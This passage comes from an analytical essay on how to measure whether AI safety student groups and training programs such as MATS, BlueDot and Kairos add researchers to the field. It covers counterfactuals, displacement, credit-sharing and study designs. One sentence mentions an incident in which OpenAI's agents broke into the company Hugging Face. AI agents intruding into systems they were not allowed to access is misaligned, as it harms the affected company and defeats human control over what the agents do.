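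Alternatively, she might have read about AI risk in the news, found SPAR by herself and reached Redwood in 2031. In that case the group added two years to her career in the field. The placement count would be the same if the group had added a whole forty-year career, which is twenty times as long. People who expect very powerful AI soon would see a smaller difference between the two cases, because they think research in 2029 will matter far more than research in 2050.

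She might also have joined Redwood in 2029 without the group, but done worse work there. Perhaps other members introduced her to a collaborator or talked her out of a weak research idea. A job title doesn't show this kind of effect, which can also be negative. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one former machine-learning engineer thought they might have improved their engineering skills more by staying in their old job. Another respondent probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the program, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

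For most students, a group's effect is to change their odds of entering the field. Suppose ten students each have a 20 percent chance of entering, and a group raises it to 30 percent. On average, three enter instead of two, so the group has added one career, but nobody can tell which of the three it was. Each of them had a two-in-three chance of entering anyway. If the organizers asked, all three could truthfully say they would probably have entered without the group, and the organizers would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

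### People who were already on their way

A student group that has no effect on careers can look effective if it attracts people who were already likely to enter the field. Imagine a university with 10,000 students, of whom 200 are already interested in AI safety. Whether or not a student group exists, 20 of those 200 will end up working on AI safety, as will 10 of the other 9,800. A group opens, and 50 of the interested students join. Five of them later enter the field, a rate of 10 percent. Among the 9,950 students who didn't join, 25 do, a rate of about 0.25 percent. Members are about 40 times as likely as other students to enter the field, even though the group had no effect.

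Real groups probably do better than that, but their records would look much the same if they didn't. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run a large online course for BlueDot Impact in 2022, later wrote that people take such a course because they are already interested in the topic. He concluded that the organizers will never know which of their students' later steps the course caused.

### Displacement and the supply of junior researchers

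Suppose Redwood had one opening and narrowly preferred the MIT student to a physics graduate. If she had gone into databases instead, he would have got the job and done it about as well. The group changed both their careers, but Redwood would have hired one new researcher either way.

The field's gain also depends on what the physicist does next. If he takes a post at another safety organization, he may displace someone there, and the chain continues until somebody either leaves the field or fills a job that would have stayed empty. The field gains a researcher if the chain ends with an empty job being filled, but if it ends with somebody leaving, the field gains only the difference between the MIT student's work and that person's.

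A placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Laura Thomas-Walters set out these two conditions in her 2026 audit of 17 training and support programs, and found that none of them had published anything on the second condition. She found that only 80,000 Hours came close, having noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

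The amount of displacement depends on whether employers are short of candidates. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research programs this year, which she considers remarkable for such a small field. She guesses that several hundred more will finish governance programs. Some people may be counted twice because they do two programs. She doesn't give the number of job openings, and couldn't find a good recent estimate of how many people work in the field.

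Employers don't seem to have room for most of these graduates. In late 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few others before quality suffers, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. They expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. The finding is more believable because MATS trains junior researchers and has reason to want them in demand.

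If a shortage of supervisors limits the number of places, another competent graduate mostly takes a place from someone similar. But Żurek also reports that many research programs accept fewer people than they have room for, apparently because too few applicants meet their standard. Someone who meets it can then take an empty place. Juniors whom employers are willing to hire may be scarce even though junior applicants are abundant. A student group might therefore add a researcher to the field by finding one exceptional student, but add nobody by sending ten more average applicants to MATS.

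Displacement is probably less of a problem in other kinds of work. Żurek finds shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. She lists chief of staff as especially hard to fill, so the Georgia Tech organizer who now has that job at METR may have added more than another research fellow would have. She acknowledges that her review is limited, because she had been around the field for four months and much of her evidence comes from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

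### Three programs and one career

If the MIT student went through the campus group, SPAR and MATS before she got her job, all three may now list her as a success.

Suppose three influences, one of them a student group, led a member to a career in AI safety. If all three were necessary, she would not have had that career without any one of them. Each could then correctly be credited with the whole career, and adding up the credit would count three careers instead of one. If any one of the three would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, because the other two would remain. In that case no single influence made a difference, yet with none of them she would be working on databases.

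The Shapley value divides the credit among the three programs so that their shares add up to one. It is calculated by adding the programs one at a time, giving full credit to the one that makes the career possible, and averaging each program's credit over all six possible orders. If all three programs are necessary, the last one added gets the credit. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. The shares are the same if any one program is enough, because the first one added gets the credit and each is first in two orders.

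The last row of the table is a mixed case in which she needed both MATS and some earlier research or teaching, which either the group or SPAR could have given her. The first number in each cell is how many careers would have been lost if that program alone had not existed, and the second is the program's Shapley value.

| What her career required | Student group | SPAR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three programs | 1; 1/3 | 1; 1/3 | 1; 1/3 |
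| Any one of the three | 0; 1/3 | 0; 1/3 | 0; 1/3 |
| MATS, and either the group or SPAR | 0; 1/6 | 0; 1/6 | 1; 2/3 |

A funder needs to know both each program's share of the credit and what would be lost without that program. Suppose three programs each spend $20,000 on the same student, who needs all three to become a safety researcher, and the funder would pay up to $30,000 for a new researcher. Each program reports that it produced one for $20,000, which is within the funder's limit, but the funder has paid $60,000 for one person. Giving each program a third of the credit shows the full cost. If any one program would have been enough, however, equal thirds don't show that the funder could cut two of the three and still get the researcher. In that case, removing any single program would change nothing, so each program's effect is zero, and a funder that looked only at those zeros might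 cut all three and lose the researcher.

The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Kairos runs SPAR and funds many campus groups. If it funded her group and all three programs were necessary, Kairos gets two thirds of the credit when each program counts separately, but only half when Kairos counts as one contributor alongside MATS. Adding a helpful professor would reduce everyone's share.

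It is often hard to tell which row applies to a real person. Adam Kaufman largely credits a conversation at a student retreat for his job at Redwood, but MATS may also have been necessary.

### How BlueDot got from 123 people to 20

BlueDot Impact has published one of the few estimates of how many people work in the field because of a course, not just how many work in it. The estimate covers an online AI alignment course that BlueDot ran in 2022, whose curriculum many student groups later adapted. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 per student.

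BlueDot estimated from CVs, profiles and application answers that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. In January 2024 it surveyed alumni, and it also searched their profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of safety work. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37 percent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 percent.

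BlueDot sorted the 105 people who made up the increase by what they had written when they applied. Eighty-five had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot credits the course with bringing them into the field, based on their survey answers and a comparison of their original plans with what they had done since.

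| | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | about £1,200 |
| Increase since the start of the course | 105 | about £1,400 |
| Credited to the course | 20 | about £7,500 |

BlueDot isn't consistent about the last row. It credits the course with all 20 in its post's conclusion, but says earlier that "most of the 20" would not be in the field otherwise. "Most" could be as few as 11, and the cost would then be nearly £14,000 each.

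Even the smaller number may be too high. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the application forms and the survey, and interested many people who had never thought about AI. Someone without a career plan in January 2022 might have entered the field by 2024 whether or not they took a course. BlueDot also says it did not know at the time who did the readings or attended each session, so the 123 may include people who dropped out after a week.

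But 20 could also be too low, because it assumes that all 85 people with tentative plans would have carried them out without the course. Many people don't do what they intend, and applicants to a course on AI alignment have a reason to say they want to work on it. If one in five would have given up, the total rises from 20 to 37. And if some of the original 18 had left the field by 2024, more than 105 people must have entered it.

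BlueDot's figures may not apply to a campus group, even one that teaches the same readings. People who apply online to an alignment course were usually looking for one, while a campus group also attracts students who come because they saw a poster offering free food. A smaller share of those students will probably enter the field, but the ones who do are more likely to have entered it because of the group.

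### AI Safety Camp and a model of a student group

AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work part-time on research projects, hired the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Arb estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot's 20 out of 342 is about 6 percent, near the bottom of that range. Both estimates depend on what participants say about themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. Arb also warned that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem much more involved afterwards may have become so without it.

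*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the only published estimate specifically for a student group. It describes a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The model covers a hypothetical group that resembles the ones at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, includes PhD students and costs $350,000. The estimate is that this group produces 50 additional "quality-adjusted research years", or about 140 per million dollars.

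One such year is a year of full-time work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool with specially designed inputs. A professor's year counts ten times as much, and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on robustness.

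The Center for AI Safety uses a simpler program as an illustration. Ten undergraduates take part, at a total cost of $200,000. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, starting two years from now and continuing until year 60. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected years of research per student and 11.6 for all ten, or 58 per million dollars. The example assumes that without the program, the students would have had the same chance of becoming scientists but would have worked on topics with no value for safety. The program therefore adds no researchers, and its entire benefit depends on the assumption about what the students would otherwise have worked on.

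The estimate for the student group changes a great deal as the model takes more into account:

| After adjusting for | Additional research years |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 |
| The chance of becoming a researcher, and in which role | 170 |
| Ability and choice of topic | 980 |
| Productivity, leaving AI research, and the lower value of later research | 50 |

The last step discounts future research by 20 percent a year, on the reasoning that early researchers in a fast-growing field have an outsized influence on it. Research done three years from now counts for about half as much as research today, and research done ten years from now counts for about a ninth as much. The student group ranks first among the four student programs in the model if the discount is much higher, because its PhD students begin research soon, and it ties for last if the discount is very low.

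The Center for AI Safety is open about the uncertainty, calling its assumptions "first-pass guesses". Most came from brief thought, with some input from people who run such programs. Switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change the result a thousandfold. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence the programs had gathered and which from the Center's own opinions. Another searched the published code for the tenfold ability advantage that the model gives to directly funded scientists, and found every ability setting equal to one.

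Even if the model's assumptions are right, its results are less favorable to student groups than the headline. In the model, one year of trojans research by one of those very able scientists is worth 84 research years and costs $500,000. The student group costs 70 percent as much and produces 60 percent as much. That group is also unusually expensive. A new group in Kairos's program starts with $500, so producing an extra researcher there might mostly take the organizers' time in the evenings.

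### What MATS alumni think would have happened

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78 percent said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is separate from the 78 percent who worked on alignment. Only 68 percent of respondents had published any alignment research, so the publication figure can't be a share of all respondents. If it is a share of only those who had published, it comes to about 38 people.

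MATS doesn't report "possibly" and "probably" separately, although they are very different answers. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly choose "possibly". Posts on LessWrong, an internet forum, were the most common kind of publication, and they take much less time than conference papers.

Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Eight percent thought it had made the quality "much higher".

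MATS asked alumni whether it had helped them in the hiring process, and only 8 percent said it hadn't. About half said it had improved their research or technical skills. But a program can help with an application that would have succeeded anyway. Żurek cites the MATS report as evidence of "significant counterfactual impact". That is a strong conclusion to draw from answers about publications and hiring by fewer than half of the alumni.

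Participants also can't observe what they would have done otherwise. Gratitude to the people who housed and fed them for a summer may bias their guesses, as may a preference for thinking they would have succeeded unaided. Respondents could more concretely imagine whether they would have taken part in MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% said they would have. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field by another route. On her reading, what MATS reports as its effect on people may instead be a measure of how well it selects them.

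The 30 percent are weaker evidence than she suggests. Someone might accept an unpaid place because they had no other route. Willingness to go without pay also depends on savings, and a committed student with rent to cover would have had to say no. The answer shows that these alumni badly wanted what MATS offered, but not whether they could have got it elsewhere.

### Kairos's reasons for claiming most of its placements

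Kairos found around 80 people in full-time safety and policy jobs. It believes that a large fraction of them got those jobs mainly because of Kairos, and it gives three reasons.

One argument is that Kairos concentrates on people who are just getting involved, who are less likely to have been heading for the field anyway. This is reasonable for a student who has never heard of AI safety, but many people in Kairos's programs have. Pathfinder supports students who have already decided to run a club about AI risk, and SPAR participants found the program and competed for a place. Kairos says many recent SPAR applicants trace their interest to news events, such as the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those applicants are too recent to be among the 80, but they show that people can come to Kairos having already partly decided to enter the field.

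Kairos also says that many of the 80 had taken part only in its own programs. This is its best evidence, because it limits how many other programs could have influenced their careers. The evidence would be stronger if Kairos said how many people this describes and how it knows. Taking part only in Kairos programs also doesn't rule out the influence of books, friends or an eight-week course at a campus group. If SPAR had not existed, some of these people would have applied to another program.

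The third reason comes from surveys that Kairos gives participants before and after its programs. These can show a real change in plans, but they have the same weaknesses as the survey at British Columbia. Comparing the answers also can't separate the program's effect from the effect of anything else that happened during those months, including the news. Kairos hasn't published the results alongside its claim.

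Together, the three reasons make it likely that Kairos mattered to a fair number of the 80, but they don't support a particular fraction. None of them addresses displacement, the possibility that somebody else would have taken many of those jobs if Kairos's participants had not applied.

### The 2026 audit and the replies to it

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety when she did her audit and had no stake in the programs. She used AI to find their published claims and checked each figure herself. Her list of 17 programs includes MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and Pathfinder, but no individual campus group. She estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into training programs in the field.

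None of the 17 programs had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. The programs that mentioned counterfactual impact had asked participants for their own opinion of it. Two programs gave a response rate for their surveys, one published a full cost per outcome, and two attached caveats to their headline figures. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

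She also noticed that the programs with the most money often published the least detail. AI Safety Camp, which has a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect. He believes the camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs didn't need one.

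The programs may work even without a comparison group, and several replies argued that Thomas-Walters had defined success too narrowly. Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to move talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have got there. MATS pays less than a job at a safety organization and carries less prestige, so he presumes that its fellows would have taken such a job if they could have got one at the time. Their choice of MATS is good evidence that they couldn't yet get hired. But most of them might have been hired a year later without it, in which case MATS gave the field one extra year of work from each. Thomas-Walters answered that programs could also measure the time until someone's first job, since it is easy to observe.

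Other readers mentioned that programs help employers. When MATS has picked someone from thousands of applicants and watched them work for three months, a small organization has much less to find out. The employers Teichman interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a person, or the word of a colleague they respected, more than job interviews or publications. So even a program that changed nobody's career could save employers weeks of work. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on the search. Student groups offer less of this help, since a place on an intro fellowship is weak evidence of ability, although an organizer's recommendation of someone she has worked with for two years might be useful.

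A commenter with experience at ML4Good, which runs short training courses, argued that average outcomes are the wrong measure. In a cohort of 15, the best three participants might achieve more than the other 12 combined, and ML4Good runs its courses mostly for them. When someone else suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute half of the impact, Thomas-Walters replied that such people are the most likely to enter the field without help, so a program may make more difference to participants who were barely admitted. Nobody offered data, and either view could be right about a particular student. If a few people account for most of the impact, a student group that produced one exceptional researcher could be worth more than a group that placed ten members in typical jobs.

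Programs can also create jobs. If a graduate founds an organization and hires six people, those six jobs are new, so nobody else had to lose them. In the MATS survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without the program. If that is true, it matters more than a few percentage points in a placement rate, and an estimate that counts each alumnus as one job would leave it out.

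Kidd's most important reply was that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He also argued that the funder's staff might judge these programs better than outside evaluators because the staff know the research. Another commenter objected that a funder looking for the best available grant is answering a different question from an evaluator who measures what a program caused. Kidd agreed that he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but thought it would be hard to hire such a team.

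At least one program, ML4Good, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a cost per outcome, but no comparison group. Coefficient Giving could also publish any assessment it has made. If it examined Kairos before committing $50 million, its staff may already have a better estimate of what student groups achieve than any available to organizers.

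## Studies that could measure a group's effect

To estimate a student group's effect, an evaluator needs to compare its members with similar people who didn't take part. Sometimes people miss out by chance. A program with 30 places turns away the applicant ranked 31st, and a university may go without a group for years because nobody there happened to start one. Researchers in other fields regularly use such cases.

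### Applicants just above and just below the line

Suppose a training program scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. Applicants who scored 71 will be very similar to those who scored 69, since a small change in a reviewer's judgment could have reversed their scores. If 40 percent of those who scored 71 later work in AI safety, compared with 25 percent of those who scored 69, the program probably caused much of the difference. A regression discontinuity study refines this comparison by accounting for the fact that applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway. The researcher plots outcomes against scores, fits a line to the applicants on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines at 70.

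Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected can be misleading. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* combined studies of medical research grants in five countries. The funded scientists appeared to gain slightly, but the gain reflected how often they had published before they applied.

The usual model for a cutoff study is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which used all the review scores and funding decisions from a Dutch competition for early-career research grants. Applicants who just cleared the funding line went on to receive more than twice as much research money as those who just missed it. According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), applicants who narrowly won between 2000 and 2008 were also 50 percent more likely to be professors by the start of 2018.

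*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that part of that gap arose because the losers stopped competing. This would complicate a study of AI safety programs. If a student narrowly misses a place at MATS, is discouraged and becomes a database engineer, her absence from the field will count as evidence that MATS works, even though she wouldn't have been rejected if MATS didn't exist.

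A study's result also depends on which outcome it measures. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that an early grant led to more research income later but no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. A study of MATS could similarly show that fellows get into more programs afterwards without showing that they do better research.

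Thomas-Walters proposed this design in her audit of training programs. Her main outcome would be full-time AI safety work eighteen months after the admission decision. Most programs already have application scores, and a researcher could look up the outcomes online.

A study of MATS could compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, but it would have to choose the cutoff carefully. For summer 2026, MATS gave applicants a composite score and sent the top 600 or so to its research streams, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. Mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of those 600, so applicants just above the 600th-place line had almost no better chance of a place than applicants just below it. The useful cutoff in each stream is between the last person who received an offer and the next person on the stream's list. MATS put about 63 applicants on waiting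 lists.

A researcher could line up each stream's list at its own cutoff and analyze the lists together. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) did something similar with the admissions cutoffs of 35 public universities in Texas and found that barely admitted students were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than barely rejected ones.

Few student groups could use this design. A group would have to score its applicants, reject those below a cutoff, keep the scores, and have many applicants near the cutoff. Open events have no cutoff. If organizers choose 32 of 58 applicants by discussing their forms, there is no ranking to show who narrowly missed out. If they admit a friend who scored below the cutoff, the people on either side of it are no longer alike.

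### Drawing lots for places

A popular intro fellowship could instead admit applicants by lottery, which would make the results easier to analyze. Suppose 80 people apply for 40 places. The organizers admit the ten they are sure about and turn down ten who clearly don't fit, which leaves 60 people for 30 places. They ask all 60 about their career plans, draw 30 names, and check what all 60 are doing two and four years later. Winners who quit early have to stay in the comparison, because the losers include similar people who would also have quit.

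Organizers may want to promise rejected applicants a place next term. This works if the study measures outcomes with a survey at the end of the first term's course, but not if it measures careers. Both sets of applicants will have taken the course by the time they start their careers, so the study can show only whether taking it a few months sooner helps.

Applicants who lose the lottery can still come to the group's open events, make friends there and find the reading list. So the lottery measures what the course adds for people who already know about the group. Having a group on campus at all could have a much larger effect, and if groups most help the people who run them, a lottery for course places would not measure that benefit.

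A lottery also requires more suitable applicants than places. The group at British Columbia had enough in its first term but probably not in its second, when only 26 people applied.

### Universities with and without a group

To measure the effect of the whole group, an evaluator has to compare universities. In an invented example, ten universities send a total of 4 graduates a year into AI safety before they each get a group in 2026, and 9 a year some years later. Ten similar universities without a group go from 3 to 6 over the same period. The first ten gained 5 a year and the others gained 3, so the estimated effect of the groups is 2 more graduates a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that stays constant at a university, such as British Columbia's distance from the main safety organizations, and of anything that affects all universities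 equally, such as news about AI. It assumes that without the groups, both sets of universities would have gained the same number.

A study could compare how many students went on to work in AI safety from universities with and without a group, and before and after a group opened. This is possible because groups have opened at different times, and 63 of the top 100 US universities still had none in July 2026. Researchers would not need a list of members. They could search for everyone who works at safety organizations and note where and when each person studied. This would also count people who never joined a group but had a friend in one.

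The assumption of equal gains is doubtful, though. According to Chin and Rodskog's AI Safety Seeding Initiative, new groups depend on a very rare student who steps forward with little guidance. A campus that has such a student in 2026 may also have several others who are becoming interested, some of whom would have entered the field without a group. The evaluator should at least leave the founders out of the count.

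Groups' start dates can be hard to establish. The University of Southern California is on the initiative's list of priority schools for new groups, although students had started one there by 2022. If that group closed, a study would be wrong to class the university as never having had one.

The results will also come late. First-years who join a new group in 2026 will graduate in 2030, and if Chin and Rodskog succeed, many of the comparison universities will have groups by then. Comparing the number of SPAR applications from each university before and after its group opened would give earlier results. Kairos runs SPAR and funds many of the groups, so it may already have the data. More applications would not prove that more people end up in the field, but a group that doesn't increase applications probably isn't redirecting many careers.

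The initiative could make the comparison far more convincing by approaching universities in random order. Its priority list has 36 schools, and its organizers say their capacity is limited. They could pair similar schools, such as Williams with Swarthmore and Ohio State with Penn State, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair to approach this year and which to approach later. Chile randomized this way in 2016, when it expanded a college-access program to more high schools.

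The evaluator would have to compare all the universities approached first with all those left until later, whether or not anyone started a group there. If only a third of the first 18 get a group, the average effect across them will be a third as large as if all of them had one, and the study will need about nine times as many universities to detect it. The delay would also have to be long enough for some students to go through university without a group. A three-year delay would be informative, but supporters who expect very powerful AI soon will not want to wait until 2029 to start groups at the other 18 universities.

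### How many people a study would need

Suppose 5 percent of similar students would enter safety careers without a course, and the course raises this to 10 percent. Luck alone can produce a gap of several points between two small classes. Researchers therefore usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 percent power. The number of people needed in each arm of the study is then roughly

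7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

The 7.85 comes from the two error limits, the term in brackets measures how much outcomes vary between people, and the divisor is the square of the difference. A slightly more exact formula gives 435.

Students at the same university share professors, local employers and a good or bad organizer, so their outcomes are not independent. A researcher learns less from 100 students on one campus than from 100 students on 100 campuses. The intra-university correlation measures how similar outcomes are within a university. If it is 0.01, a typical campus's true rate would be about two percentage points above or below the average. With 100 participants at each university, each arm would then need 1 + (99 × 0.01) = 1.99 times as many people as it would if outcomes were independent, or about 870 people at nine universities.

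| Rate without the group | Rate with the group | People in each arm, if individuals draw lots | Universities in each arm, with 100 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 435 | 9 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,210 | 45 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 | 47 |

A rise of five percentage points is optimistic but not absurd. BlueDot credits its 2022 course with bringing roughly 6 percent of its students into the field, though those students had sought out a course on AI alignment. If the true effect is two points, a study of the top 100 US universities would need to include nearly all of them.

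The correlation of 0.01 is also a guess. It could easily be 0.05 if Boston's advantages over Vancouver are typical of the differences between campuses. The study would then need 26 universities in each arm to detect even the five-point effect. Pairing similar universities would reduce that number somewhat.

A university without a group has no participants to follow. The evaluator could advertise the same interest form on every campus before randomly choosing which campuses get a group, and follow the first 100 students who fill it in.

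No single group could quickly run a lottery this large. Georgia Tech's group, with about 169 places and roughly as many rejected applicants, would need between two and three years. British Columbia's would need about 15 terms as busy as its first. But 15 groups the size of British Columbia's could together reach the required size in one term if they used the same forms and the same definition of a safety career.

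A study of a training program needs fewer people if the program has a larger effect. With 63 people on each side of the admissions cutoff, which the waiting lists at MATS might allow, a simple comparison could detect a rise from 40 to 65 percent. A proper discontinuity analysis needs several times as many people because it also has to estimate how outcomes vary with applicants' scores on each side of the cutoff.

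### A conference that seemed to change nothing

The closest existing study is *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024). EAGx is a series of conferences for people interested in effective altruism. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees of the Australian conference shortly before it began in September 2023 and again about six months later. They put the same questions to people who had some contact with the movement in Australia but did not attend. The questions covered donations, friendships, views on which causes matter, and how recently people had done things like volunteer or apply for a job in the movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not ask anyone how the conference had affected them.

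Both groups changed very little, and by about the same amount. Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference, and Fodor and Tidmarsh think their question caused it, because they asked about the past six months. People who give once a year, just before the Australian tax year ends in June, would have reported a large donation in the first survey and nothing in the second.

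Attendees started with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees. A difference-in-differences study can adjust for different starting points, but not for groups that were already changing at different rates. The attendees were probably younger, and students may change their level of involvement faster than people with settled jobs.

The study was also small, with only 78 people completing both surveys. The attendees among them were about 15 percent of everyone at the conference. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had a 22.8 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference on the survey's scales, and that an 80 percent chance would require about 200 people in each group. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20 percent on most measures, but a smaller effect could still be worthwhile.

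The study could also easily have missed a few large changes. A member of the team behind the conferences replied that much of the events' value probably comes from a handful of people who find a new role or collaborator. One commenter said their first EAGx led them to change careers completely. If a tenth of attendees changed that much, the study would have included only about four of them.

The evaluation cost roughly A$10,000, including the value of about 100 hours of work. A student group that starts with $500 could not afford this, but it is a small amount compared with the $50 million Kairos has just raised.

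Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could randomly admit half of about 60 borderline applicants. This would deal with most of the differences between the groups, but with 30 people in each, the study could detect only an enormous effect, such as a rise from 5 to 33 percent. They also tried to recruit a comparison group of people who had been accepted but couldn't come. One conference had too few, but several years of conferences might provide enough. Student groups could do the same with little effort by keeping the names of people who were accepted to the intro fellowship but then had a timetable clash. Some of these people will have been less keen than they claimed, so asking about career plans on the application form would help account for this.

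ML4Good, which runs short training courses, may produce the next such study. It tried to account for alumni who didn't reply to its survey, and it chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, though not before the courses ran. After Thomas-Walters's audit, it said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Asking employers about the runner-up

Even a perfect lottery for places on the course could show that the course got ten more people into safety jobs, but it would not show whether they had taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to others.

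Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, as soon as they choose someone, which other finalists they considered and what they would have done without the person they chose. They might have hired someone nearly as good, advertised again, or left the job empty. The question takes a few minutes, but managers will forget the runner-up if they are asked later. They also have a reason to exaggerate the gap between the two candidates, having just chosen one over the other, so it would help to look up what the runner-up does next. How long jobs stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also be useful checks.

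A student group with five alumni in the field would learn little from asking five managers. Kairos or Coefficient Giving could ask every organization it funds and break the answers down by type of job. A group could then apply the result for junior researchers to its alumni who are junior researchers.

### The dispute over randomizing

A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round and follow all of them for three to five years. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters. He also argued that slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who are scarcer than good fellows. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them take anyone. The most important results, such as new organizations, typically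 take 6 to 18 months to appear.

The point about mentors is a serious practical obstacle. The point about quality depends on how well anyone can judge which applicants are better. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how MATS mentors later rated their fellows. Mentors see more than the application, but the difference between the last fellow accepted and the first one rejected is probably small. Another commenter thought the ranking of the top applicants, up to twice the number of places, was largely noise, and proposed giving the unlucky ones a certificate saying they had been good enough. MATS could get around the mentors' objection by asking each mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, then choosing between them at random.

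In the same reply, Kidd listed reasons he might be wrong. One was that MATS could be doing harm by choosing fellows badly and might be able to fix this quickly and cheaply. He also asked how an organization that feels it is at war could run a trial.

Thomas-Walters answered that the shortage of time is a reason to use her design, a retrospective study of past applicants. Such a study doesn't make any cohort worse or assign mentors people they didn't choose. The global health commenter agreed that there was no reason not to do one, but distrusted retrospective studies because a program could analyze its own data in private and publish only flattering results. To prevent this, a program could publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the outcomes. The people who decide which jobs count should also not know which applicants got in.

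Thomas-Walters didn't fully answer the objection about exceptional people. ML4Good runs its courses mostly for the best three participants, and a study of the 15th and 16th applicants wouldn't measure the effect on them. *Wanna Get Away?*, a paper on selective schools, explains that estimating the effect on applicants well above a cutoff requires stronger assumptions. Thomas-Walters may be right that the strongest applicants would mostly have entered the field anyway, but a cutoff study can't test this. Her design would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it would help much less in deciding whether to fund the program at all.

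A lottery could include the strongest applicants, but there are too few exceptional people for a comparison among them to detect an effect. Detailed histories may be the best available evidence about them. One of the EAGx researchers suggested interviewing people in influential jobs, and their friends, about where they would probably have ended up otherwise. Friends at least have less reason than a program's own staff to credit the program.

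Kidd's objections hardly apply to student groups. Intro fellowships don't have scarce mentors choosing the participants, and organizers who have to pick 32 people from 58 short forms already make fairly arbitrary decisions. The main difficulties for student groups are small numbers and the disappointment of the people they turn away.

### Consent and Talent Commons

Applicants give a program their details for admissions decisions, and following their careers for research is a different purpose. A program that wants to study past applicants should ask their permission or, where the law allows, document why its interest in the research outweighs their interest in being left alone. It should also replace names with codes before the analysis and avoid publishing results about individuals. A checkbox on the application form is enough to get permission from future applicants.

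Rejected applicants' privacy needs particular care. Someone who was turned down for a reading group at 19 may not want its organizers to look her up at 23. Replacing names with codes won't hide much in a small group, because people can recognize someone from a detail such as a job at Redwood.

Talent Commons, the shared database that Kairos is piloting with several American organizations, could partly solve the problem of small samples. Kairos hopes it will also support a common application form across research programs. If several programs used the same form and stored their scores and decisions together, a researcher could pool the applicants they narrowly rejected.

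People will be able to see and add to their Talent Commons profiles, or opt out. Because they can opt out, the database will tend to lose those who leave AI safety. When people join, Talent Commons could ask separately whether researchers may keep a coded record of their later careers even if they withdraw from the job search. Some would refuse, and the study should report how many.

The database could also change the outcome it is meant to track, since people listed there will find jobs more easily if employers search it. Comparing them with unlisted people would then partly measure the effect of the listing. Kairos also has a stake in the results because it runs several of the programs, so it would be better to give an outside researcher a coded copy of the data.

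### A record that volunteers could keep

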